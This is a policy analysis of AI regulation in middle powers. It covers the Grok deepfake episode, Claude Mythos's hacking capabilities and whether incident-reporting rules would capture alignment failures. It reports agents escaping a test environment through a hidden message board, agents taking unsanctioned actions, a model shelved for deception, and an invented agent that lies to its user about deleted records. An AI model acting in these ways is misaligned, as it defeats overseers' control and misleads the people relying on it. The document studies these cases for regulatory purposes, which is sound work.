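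Even these fines are on hold for at least a year from January 2026. The ministry can still investigate and issue corrective orders, but it plans to investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations that cause serious social problems. As of early December, it appears to have announced no investigations or corrective orders under the Act. Businesses have welcomed the restraint. In October, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, cited Korea as a reference for other countries. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, notes that the first year put guidance ahead of punishment.

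A grace period is reasonable while companies are still asking the help desk whether the law applies to them. The limit on investigations is harder to defend for the safety duty. The Assembly passed the law without a record of harm, but the ministry now wants something close to one before it will investigate a company, and a near miss would probably not qualify.

### Pressure to amend the Act

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Two relate to alignment failure. Kim Hyun, of the governing Democratic Party, wants companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risk that it malfunctions when connected to outside systems. Kim Sung-won, of the opposition People Power Party, wants the state to be able to designate and manage models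 that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

Kim Sung-won's bill would let officials designate efficient models that the compute threshold misses. Its sponsors appeal to a capability signal, arguing that high-performance models are making new threats real. They introduced the bill 13 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but 안 does not report that they mentioned the break-in, and Kim Hyun's bill came before it.

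The South Korean government is more cautious about new AI laws. In November it adopted a framework for AI legislation that relies first on the Basic Act and other existing laws, and reserves new statutes for areas with gaps, such as defence and national security (서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026)). The framework applies the gap test, which South Korea did not use when it passed the Basic Act.

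Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, takes a similar view of new rules but sees a gap in the current ones. An agent can take many steps in a short time, so after an accident it may be hard to tell which step went wrong and whether the developer or the operator was responsible. Jung wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct what happened, and wants the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before legislating. A record-keeping rule should pass that assessment fairly easily, because there is little to assess without the records.

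### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. It sets up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan, but it has no list of high-risk uses, no compute threshold and no penalties. The government justified the law by citing many people's anxiety about AI rather than a record of harm. It also argued that Japan was behind in developing and using the technology, and that existing criminal and sector laws needed a supplement.

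Without a sanction, the Act is not binding law. Its closest equivalent to a regulatory power is Article 16, which tells the state to do several things:

- collect information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad;
- analyse cases in which AI, developed or used for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods, has infringed people's rights or interests;
- consider countermeasures;
- give companies and others guidance, advice and information based on the results.

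Article 7 says that businesses must cooperate with the state's measures, but nothing happens under the Act to one that doesn't.

Japan's approach could help gather evidence for a later law. Officials can question a company without first proving that it broke a rule, and the company may answer more candidly when the answer can't lead to a fine. Many Japanese firms follow official guidance anyway, because they will need the same ministry's goodwill again. A refusal would help to show that voluntary cooperation is not dependable, which was one of the conditions Britain set in 2024 for passing a law.

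The Act's wording suits misuse better than alignment failure. Officials must analyse cases where someone's rights have already been harmed and where the purpose was improper or the method inappropriate. If an AI agent exceeds its permissions while doing legitimate work for a careful company, there may be no improper purpose or inappropriate method. Officials could still study the case under their broader task of following trends in AI, which does not depend on harm, but they would have to hear about it first, and the Act does not require anyone to report incidents.

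The Japanese government's early interventions concerned publicly visible problems, which officials did not need an investigation to discover. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI to avoid infringing copyright with Sora 2, a video generator that people were using to depict well-known anime characters. Masaaki Taira, then the digital minister, suggested that the government could use the Act if the company did not respond. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images made with Grok. An inquiry was more useful for finding out why the safeguards had failed and what the company would change, but officials depended on the company for those answers.

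Korea and Japan each have half of a workable system for collecting such evidence. The Korean ministry can inspect a company's premises and compel it to hand over data, but has promised to do so only in extreme cases. The Japanese government can open an inquiry without waiting for a death, but can't compel an answer. The Diet could fix much of Japan's weakness without regulating any use of AI, by adding a penalty for refusing to answer an Article 16 inquiry or answering it falsely.

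## How governments responded to the Grok images and to Claude Mythos

In January 2026, Japan and many other countries confronted X over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In April, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. The Grok images harmed real people and anyone could see them, whereas Mythos Preview was not known to have harmed anybody, so the case for acting on it rested on what it could do. The two events allow a rough comparison of how governments respond to visible harm and to evidence of a dangerous capability.

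### The scale of the Grok episode

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of women and children by undressing them or putting them in bikinis. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

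Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65%, or just over three million, were sexualised images of men, women and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

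The Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and neither estimate measures how many of the people shown had consented. Even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate were made without consent, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake pornography held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok posted its answers in public. They could not do the same for images people made privately in Grok's app and website. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and later stopped its Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Even then, the app and website still let users generate sexual content, so the restrictions mainly affected public images.

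The Grok images were a case of misuse, since Grok was giving users what they asked for. They also showed a failure of safeguards, and Canada's privacy commissioner later treated the case that way.

### Blocks, notices and investigations

India acted first. On 2 January its IT ministry ordered X to remove obscene content and report back within 72 hours. The ministry warned that X could lose its legal immunity for users' posts, according to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of Grok AI*. X promised to comply with Indian law, but officials sent a second notice because the company had said little about what it would change in Grok, Outlook Business reports in *Grok Content Concerns*. By 11 January X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, government sources told the Deccan Herald in *Grok AI obscene content*, but these figures don't show what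 X would change in Grok.

Malaysia and Indonesia went further and blocked Grok. Malaysia announced a temporary ban on 11 January, citing "repeated misuse", according to ThePrint. Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, relied on the country's strict anti-pornography laws. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) shows that both blocks were in place by 12 January. Malaysia's regulator also planned legal action against X, but the country restored access before the end of January, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

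A block is a crude measure because it also stops people from using the chatbot for homework. But it needs no long investigation, and it gives the company an immediate reason to negotiate. X tightened its restrictions within days of the two blocks, but India, Britain and others were also pressing it at the time, so it is unclear which government's pressure led to the change.

Britain and Canada opened formal investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs the same day that the investigation "must not take months and months" (Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*). The investigation was still open on 14 October. Ofcom had by then paused its work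 on X's duties to children to concentrate on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) extended an existing investigation of X on 15 January and opened another into xAI. On 11 June he found that both companies had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards. *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (Bryant) reports that users could at one point create and share more than 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour. The privacy law was already in force and applied even though it does not mention chatbots, so it passed the gap test for this harm at least in part. But the commissioner cannot fine companies under it, which leaves a gap in enforcement.

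Brazil, whose AI bill had not passed, also had to use existing law.

### Britain's new offences

Most of these governments used existing powers. Britain also brought new criminal law into force, though it had written some of that law before the scandal.

Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had also made it a crime to create one or ask someone else to, but ministers had not brought that section into force. On 12 January Kendall promised to do so that week. The justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the regulations on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February (Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*).

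A Liberal Democrat peer asked why ministers had treated the matter as urgent only after the Grok scandal, when they had held the power for months, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*. The question is fair, and the existing power also helps explain how quickly ministers acted. Parliament had already debated and passed the offence, so only a minister's signature was needed.

The episode also exposed a gap in the rules for companies. If a man asks Grok's account on X to undress a colleague in a photograph, the image appears in public, so X has duties under the Online Safety Act. If he makes the same image in Grok's separate app, it generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or he can share it with other users there. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images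 by the standalone service. Officials knew of the general problem before the scandal, and Kendall had discussed how to regulate chatbots with a Commons committee on 3 December 2025.

Ministers used a bill that was already before Parliament to deal with this. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it:

- makes it a crime to make or supply a tool that can generate fake intimate images;
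- requires platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a report;
- bans AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material;
- lets the technology secretary make regulations that bring other chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

In January Kendall had spoken of banning tools "designed to" create such images. That wording would have covered specialist apps but probably not a general chatbot. The factsheet's wording, "can generate", is broader and might cover Grok. *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, by the law firm Wiggin, says the Act also makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

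The regulation-making power does not bind any company until a minister uses it. It covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or assist certain serious offences. That wording fits cases where people misuse a chatbot much better than cases where a model does something illegal on its own.

India's synthetic-media rules also took effect that winter. They enacted proposals that the IT ministry had already made, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*. The Grok images may therefore have sped up the rules, but they did not inspire them.

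### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

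An attacker who finds a flaw also needs an exploit, a way of using the flaw to crash a machine or take control of it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to a group of large technology and financial companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered them free use worth up to $100 million.

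Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that outsiders could confirm only half of what Anthropic said. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them measuring exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

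The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure because no good test existed. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software maintained by volunteers, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Users elsewhere reported unusually few false alarms, though, which saves experts a lot of time.

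A seven-month lead suggests that governments had until about November 2026, when ordinary progress would bring other developers to the same level if the trend continued. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many companies would have such models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### Who was told, and what they did

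Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing Claude Mythos's abilities with American officials. It also gave early access to Britain's AI Security Institute. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, choosing them for the importance of their software. It did not name the countries, and giving a power company access does not necessarily give its government access.

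A private company therefore decided when most middle powers would learn of the danger and whether anyone in those countries could use the model to prepare for it. They could read the test results that AISI published, but those results still depended on another government's access to the model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* ends by advising organisations to install security updates, control who has access, keep logs and use the government's existing Cyber Essentials scheme.

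Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* (2026) records that Singapore's digital minister answered a parliamentary question on 5 May with guidance on AI-enabled cyber risks to the financial system and critical infrastructure. The timing suggests a connection with Mythos, but Digital Policy Alert's summary of the answer refers to AI-enabled risks in general. The connection is similarly uncertain for the defensive measures that India's junior IT minister listed in July. None of these measures binds developers.

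The table counts days from 31 December 2025 for Grok and from 7 April 2026 for Mythos Preview.

| Event | Country | Response | Days elapsed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | India | Notice to X | 2 | Yes, under existing law |
| Grok | Malaysia | Temporary block | 11 | Yes, under existing powers |
| Grok | Indonesia | Temporary block | 12 at most | Yes, under existing law |
| Grok | United Kingdom | Ofcom investigation | 12 | Existing duties; no decision by mid-October |
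| Grok | United Kingdom | Offence of creating intimate deepfakes in force | 37 | Yes, passed in 2025 |
| Grok | India | Synthetic-media rules in force | 51 | Yes, new but already proposed |
| Grok | United Kingdom | Crime and Policing Act | 119 | Yes, new, though the chatbot duties need regulations |
| Grok | Canada | Finding that X and xAI broke privacy law | 162 | Existing law; no fine |
| Mythos Preview | Singapore | Guidance on AI cyber risks | 28 | No |
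| Mythos Preview | United Kingdom | AISI tests and security advice | 65 at most | No |

### Do victims make the difference?

Governments seem at first to respond with law when a harm has identifiable victims and with advice when the evidence is what a model can do. There is good reason to expect this, because voters easily understand the harm when a minister describes a woman whose photograph Grok altered. Few voters can judge what it means for a model to finish a 32-step attack simulation, and experts were still arguing about Mythos Preview two months later.

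The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, however, because the table includes only two responses to Mythos Preview, and one of those may not have been about Mythos. Governments also tend to warn banks and utilities about cyber threats in private, so a financial regulator could have given its banks firm instructions without announcing them.

The existence of victims did not reliably lead to new law either. The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia were temporary and relied on powers those governments already had. Britain and India did make new rules, but each government had either a text written before the scandal or a bill to which it could add one. No government had a partly written law on models with dangerous hacking abilities. This pattern supports a rival explanation, that governments act quickly when the legal work is already done.

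Britain is a partial test of that explanation. After April, ministers could have amended the country's cyber security bill to require reports about dangerous capabilities, but it was not until October, after the Hugging Face break-in, that they said they might strengthen it against loss of control. Having a bill to amend was therefore not enough, though this one was poorly suited to the purpose because it does not regulate AI developers.

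The two companies had also behaved differently. X was serving these images to the public in each country, and governments could fine it, block it or withdraw its immunity. Anthropic had kept its model off the market and told officials about it, so governments had nothing to block. A law requiring developers to withhold such models would not have changed what Anthropic was doing, but it would have bound the next developer, who might be less careful.

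The attack on Britain's pensions department seems to have done more damage than the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but only Australia could name the model's developer, and only Australia responded by proposing duties for developers. This suggests that having a company to hold responsible matters at least as much to a government's response as having many victims, though two cases can't settle the question, and Australia already had a 2024 draft to draw on.

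Singapore's election law is a clearer exception to the simple rule, since ministers acted before a deepfake had disrupted a vote at home. But they had an obvious remedy, which was to let an official order fake videos taken down. With Mythos Preview, the most urgent task was to repair software, and a ministry can do that faster by giving engineers good advice than by drafting a statute. Advice was probably the right first response, but the need for quick repairs does not explain why governments stopped there, since a duty to notify them of the next such model would not have delayed any repairs.

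Another difficulty is that AI models can advance faster than laws can be passed. Britain passed the Crime and Policing Act 119 days after the surge in Grok images, which is fast for legislation, but Anthropic took only 63 days to follow Mythos Preview with a modestly stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5.

Britain's new power over chatbots suggests one way round this. Parliament could authorise ministers in advance to impose testing or reporting duties on frontier developers, and ministers could do so when a worrying result emerged. But they would still have to choose to act. Ministers waited months to bring the offence of creating intimate deepfakes into force after Parliament passed it, and did so only when such images were already on millions of screens.

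## Whether incident reports would record an alignment failure

Anyone could see the Grok images on X, so nobody needed to report them to a government. But an AI agent that gets round a control or misleads its user may leave no visible trace. If a government wants evidence of such failures before it legislates, as India's committee did when it proposed a national database, it depends on somebody filing a report.

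### How an event becomes a record

Four things have to happen before an official can read about an event:

1. someone notices that something has gone wrong;
2. they work out that an AI system was involved;
3. they decide that the event meets a definition of a reportable incident;
4. they file a report with a body that will keep it.

Even a developer with full records can fail to notice a breakout. OpenAI widened its investigation into hacking by its agents after finding evidence of other breakouts, which it had apparently not recognised when they happened, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*, which cites Reuters. A victim sees only the intrusion, so it is harder for them to tell whether AI was responsible. In November, British ministers could publicly cite little more than the speed and nature of the attack on their pensions department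 as a sign that AI was involved.

Events can be lost at each of the four steps, so if each step succeeded half the time, officials would hear of one event in 16. Fraud victims usually notice that their money is gone. But if an AI system hides what it has done, the event may go unnoticed, and a better reporting form or a shorter deadline won't help.

### The OECD's definitions and reporting form

The definition that India's committee borrowed comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

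- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. A serious incident is one that kills someone, does serious harm of the other kinds, or seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

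These definitions could include alignment failures, because they cover malfunctions, interactions between AI agents, and harm that occurs while a company is still developing a system. But they also cover deliberate misuse without distinguishing it from unintended harm, so a minister could not tell from the number of incidents alone how many were unintended. A government that collected reports of incidents but not hazards would also have no record of near misses.

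Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned the definitions into a reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They found 88 possible questions in four existing frameworks and kept 29. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

This form can record a near miss, because "hazard" is one of the answers for severity, but it is less suited to recording an alignment failure. For the AI system's role, a person can choose "direct cause", "contributing factor" or "other", or can blame inaction, human error, a breach of legal rules, or people who misused the system or relied on it too much. Someone reporting the Hugging Face break-in would probably choose "direct cause", as would someone reporting a medical scanner that misread an X-ray. The form has an optional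 question about how autonomous the system was, but an analyst who wanted to count alignment failures would still have to read the descriptions. The names of the model and its developer are also optional, so a complete report might not identify either.

A national authority could fix most of this by adding one answer option to the form, for systems that acted outside their instructions, and by requiring people who file reports to name the model if they know it. Perset and colleagues expect governments to adapt the form in this way.

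### What public databases hold

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has drawn on news reports, using software that scans established outlets in real time and identifies incidents and hazards. In 2025, Perset and colleagues wanted to add submissions from the public.

Private groups run several other databases, including the AI Incident Database, that accept submissions and filter them before publication. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that these databases often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and neither companies nor governments have committed to it. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, report that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database mainly collect cases the media has already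 covered, which are probably a small fraction of the total.

Incidents that cause obvious harm are more likely to be recorded. Wei and Heim's examples of harm include a scam that cost US$25.6 million and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Journalists are much less likely to hear about an agent that exceeds its permissions but breaks nothing. If a ministry finds few alignment failures in a public database, it therefore can't tell whether they are rare or unreported.

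Companies' own publications have the same bias. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, searched for serious-incident reporting frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic and OpenAI did regularly publish useful reports on people misusing their models, but misuse by customers is less embarrassing for a developer than bad behaviour by its own model.

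### Lessons from other industries

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They identified seven choices that designers of such systems must make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable |
| Who sends and who receives reports | Users, victims, outside experts, employees, companies, governments |
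| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The stage at which a risk gets reported is especially important for alignment failure. Wei and Heim use "hazard" to mean a flaw in the system itself, which is narrower than the OECD's use. If an AI agent tends to ignore limits on its access, that tendency is a hazard, and connecting the agent to a company's network creates a "situation". It would be a near miss if the agent tried to open the payroll files and a password stopped it, and harm if it got in and changed someone's salary.

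Near misses are usually much more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but at 300 to one, a country with ten harmful failures a year could have 3,000 near misses to learn from.

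Governments usually make companies report severe harm and leave near misses to voluntary channels. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends starting the same way with AI. Reporting would be compulsory for narrowly defined, high-severity events and voluntary for the rest, because a broad or vague duty could discourage reporting or leave officials with too many poor reports.

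Voluntary reporting systems have a mixed record. The American aviation scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it in place of the aviation regulator and removes the names of those who report. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railway regulator copied the scheme and put NASA in charge, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined.

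Wei and Heim doubt that incident reporting in AI would follow the example of aviation. AI developers compete hard and guard technical details, and their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting schemes. Britain's AISI could collect reports as NASA does, since it has no power to punish and companies already work with it. But it might have the same problem as the railway scheme, because a developer that sees no benefit in reporting can stay out.

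Compulsory systems collect more reports from companies, but what they collect depends on how they define an incident. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Agreeing on a definition can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

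If governments require reports only for severe incidents, most early evidence of alignment failure would come through voluntary reports, which AI developers have little reason to make.

### The European and Californian duties

Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. South Korea is the only middle power among them. Other middle powers may have to rely on what developers tell regulators abroad.

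The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how. Signing the Code is optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Commission could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

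| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the model and the chain of events. A root-cause analysis can follow, and must cover any safeguards that failed or that the model or a user bypassed. That analysis is the part most likely to show whether a person misused the model or the model acted on its own.

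The Code's reporting commitment does not require developers to report a near miss on its own, but they must include data on near misses that form a pattern connected to a serious incident. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and underperforms, but the commitment requires developers to report deception only if it leads to one of the harms in the table.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It also wants developers to keep records before anything goes wrong, because evidence of what led to an incident is easy to lose or overwrite.

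California's duty is narrower. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a year after vetoing the earlier bill on catastrophic AI risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

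- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in property damage. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that legislators added the condition of death or injury to the clauses on weights and loss of control late in the bill's passage. The clause on deception is now the only one that requires no harm. It is closer to a duty to report alignment failure as such than anything in the European reporting commitment, but it does not apply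 to deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to US$1 million.

### Who else sees the reports

Neither reporting duty provides for passing reports to a foreign government. European developers' reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. California's authorities may share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's open-records law.

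California's Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary from 2027, with the information anonymised and combined. Officials in Singapore might learn from it that California had received four reports of deception, but probably not which models were involved or whether Singaporean banks were using them.

European and American officials could still warn an ally privately. The companies can also tell anyone they like, but their published promises in 2025 did little for middle powers. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic promised to notify the American government if a model needed stronger protection, while Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" of some serious risks. Several leading developers had agreed to share information with one another about threats and dangerous capabilities.

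### Four events and two reporting duties

The table applies the definitions to an attack by people using AI, the models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, a model that OpenAI withheld in September, and an invented case of an agent that hides a mistake. The OECD column gives only each case's classification, because the OECD's definitions do not require anyone to report.

| Event | OECD category | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
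|---|---|---|---|
| People attack a government department with AI's help | Incident | Yes, if the breach is serious and the developer knows or suspects its model's role | No |
| Agents escape a test and break into Hugging Face | Incident | Probably, if the Act covers the models | Arguable, under the clause on deception |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests | Hazard at most | No | Probably not, though a summary might mention it |
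| An agent hides a mistake from its user | Hazard, or incident if it causes harm | No, unless the harm is serious | No |

After an attack like the one on Britain's pensions department, the European commitment would give the model's developer five days to inform the AI Office. The commitment does not say that the victim must be in the EU. But the developer would first have to link its model to the attack, which is unlikely if the model was open-weight. SB 53 would not apply if people directed the attack, however much damage it did, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Brazil's pending bill would require a report if the attack interrupted critical infrastructure.

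In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the escape from OpenAI's test environment with the AI minister. According to her letter, the agents got past their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. A break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer following the Code would report it to the AI Office within five days. OpenAI could object that the main model was internal and had never been put on the European market. But the Code refers to incidents throughout a model's life, which supports counting those that happen before release, and several models took part.

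Even a clear duty to report might not have given the Commission much warning. If the five-day deadline had run from 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the report would have been due on 21 July, the day OpenAI made its public disclosure. If OpenAI had complied, officials would have received a fuller account than the public did, but the Commission could not yet have forced it to comply.

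Under SB 53, OpenAI's loss of control was not a reportable incident by itself, because nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception might apply, since the agents used a hidden channel to get around their developer's controls. OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, so it could not easily claim that they were meant to provoke deception. It could still argue that using a message board deceives nobody, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The second argument would be awkward because OpenAI had called the episode a warning shot. The reporting duty also applies only if OpenAI had trained at least one model involved with more than 10^26 operations.

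AISI saw a related problem in its own tests between 25 and 28 July. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, and one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It found no resulting real-world harm, so the European duty would probably not have applied. The British government knew about the actions because its own staff were running the tests.

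OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

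This was a hazard under the OECD's definition if the model could plausibly have done harm, though OpenAI could argue that withholding the model removed the danger. The EU's Code did not require an incident report because no harm occurred. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI may have found the problem in such a test. If OpenAI used the model internally and assessed it for catastrophic risk, its next summary for California should cover that assessment.

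California has a good reason for the exclusion. Testers try to make models misbehave, and a developer that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. But shelving a finished model is rare and costly, and a government could require a short report when it happens without asking for every test result. If three developers shelved models for deception in the same year, that would be strong evidence of a shared problem. A company might avoid the duty by giving a commercial reason for the delay, so the law would also need to protect employees who report the real one.

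An agent hiding its own mistake is the hardest case to record. Suppose a property manager uses an AI agent to organise tenants' repair requests. The agent accidentally deletes 60 requests, recovers 45 from old emails, and tells the manager that the records are complete. This is deception, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. The Code asks developers to help users report serious incidents, but the manager doesn't know that any requests are missing.

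If one of the 15 missing requests concerned a faulty boiler that later killed a tenant, the developer would have ten days to tell the AI Office once it knew or suspected that its model was involved. To discover that, someone would have to trace the death to the boiler, then to the missing request and finally to the agent's false statement, though the problem would have been easiest to find on the day the agent lied.

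### Reporting behaviour before it causes harm

Two bills in the US Congress would give more weight to a model's behavior. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), says that the bill would require reports within 72 hours and that three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident do not require harm. PYMNTS reports that a separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

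A duty of this kind would probably cover the July escape however it had ended. It might also cover some of what OpenAI saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on how the law treated tests. It would apply less clearly to the property manager's agent, which misled a customer without necessarily trying to escape anyone's control.

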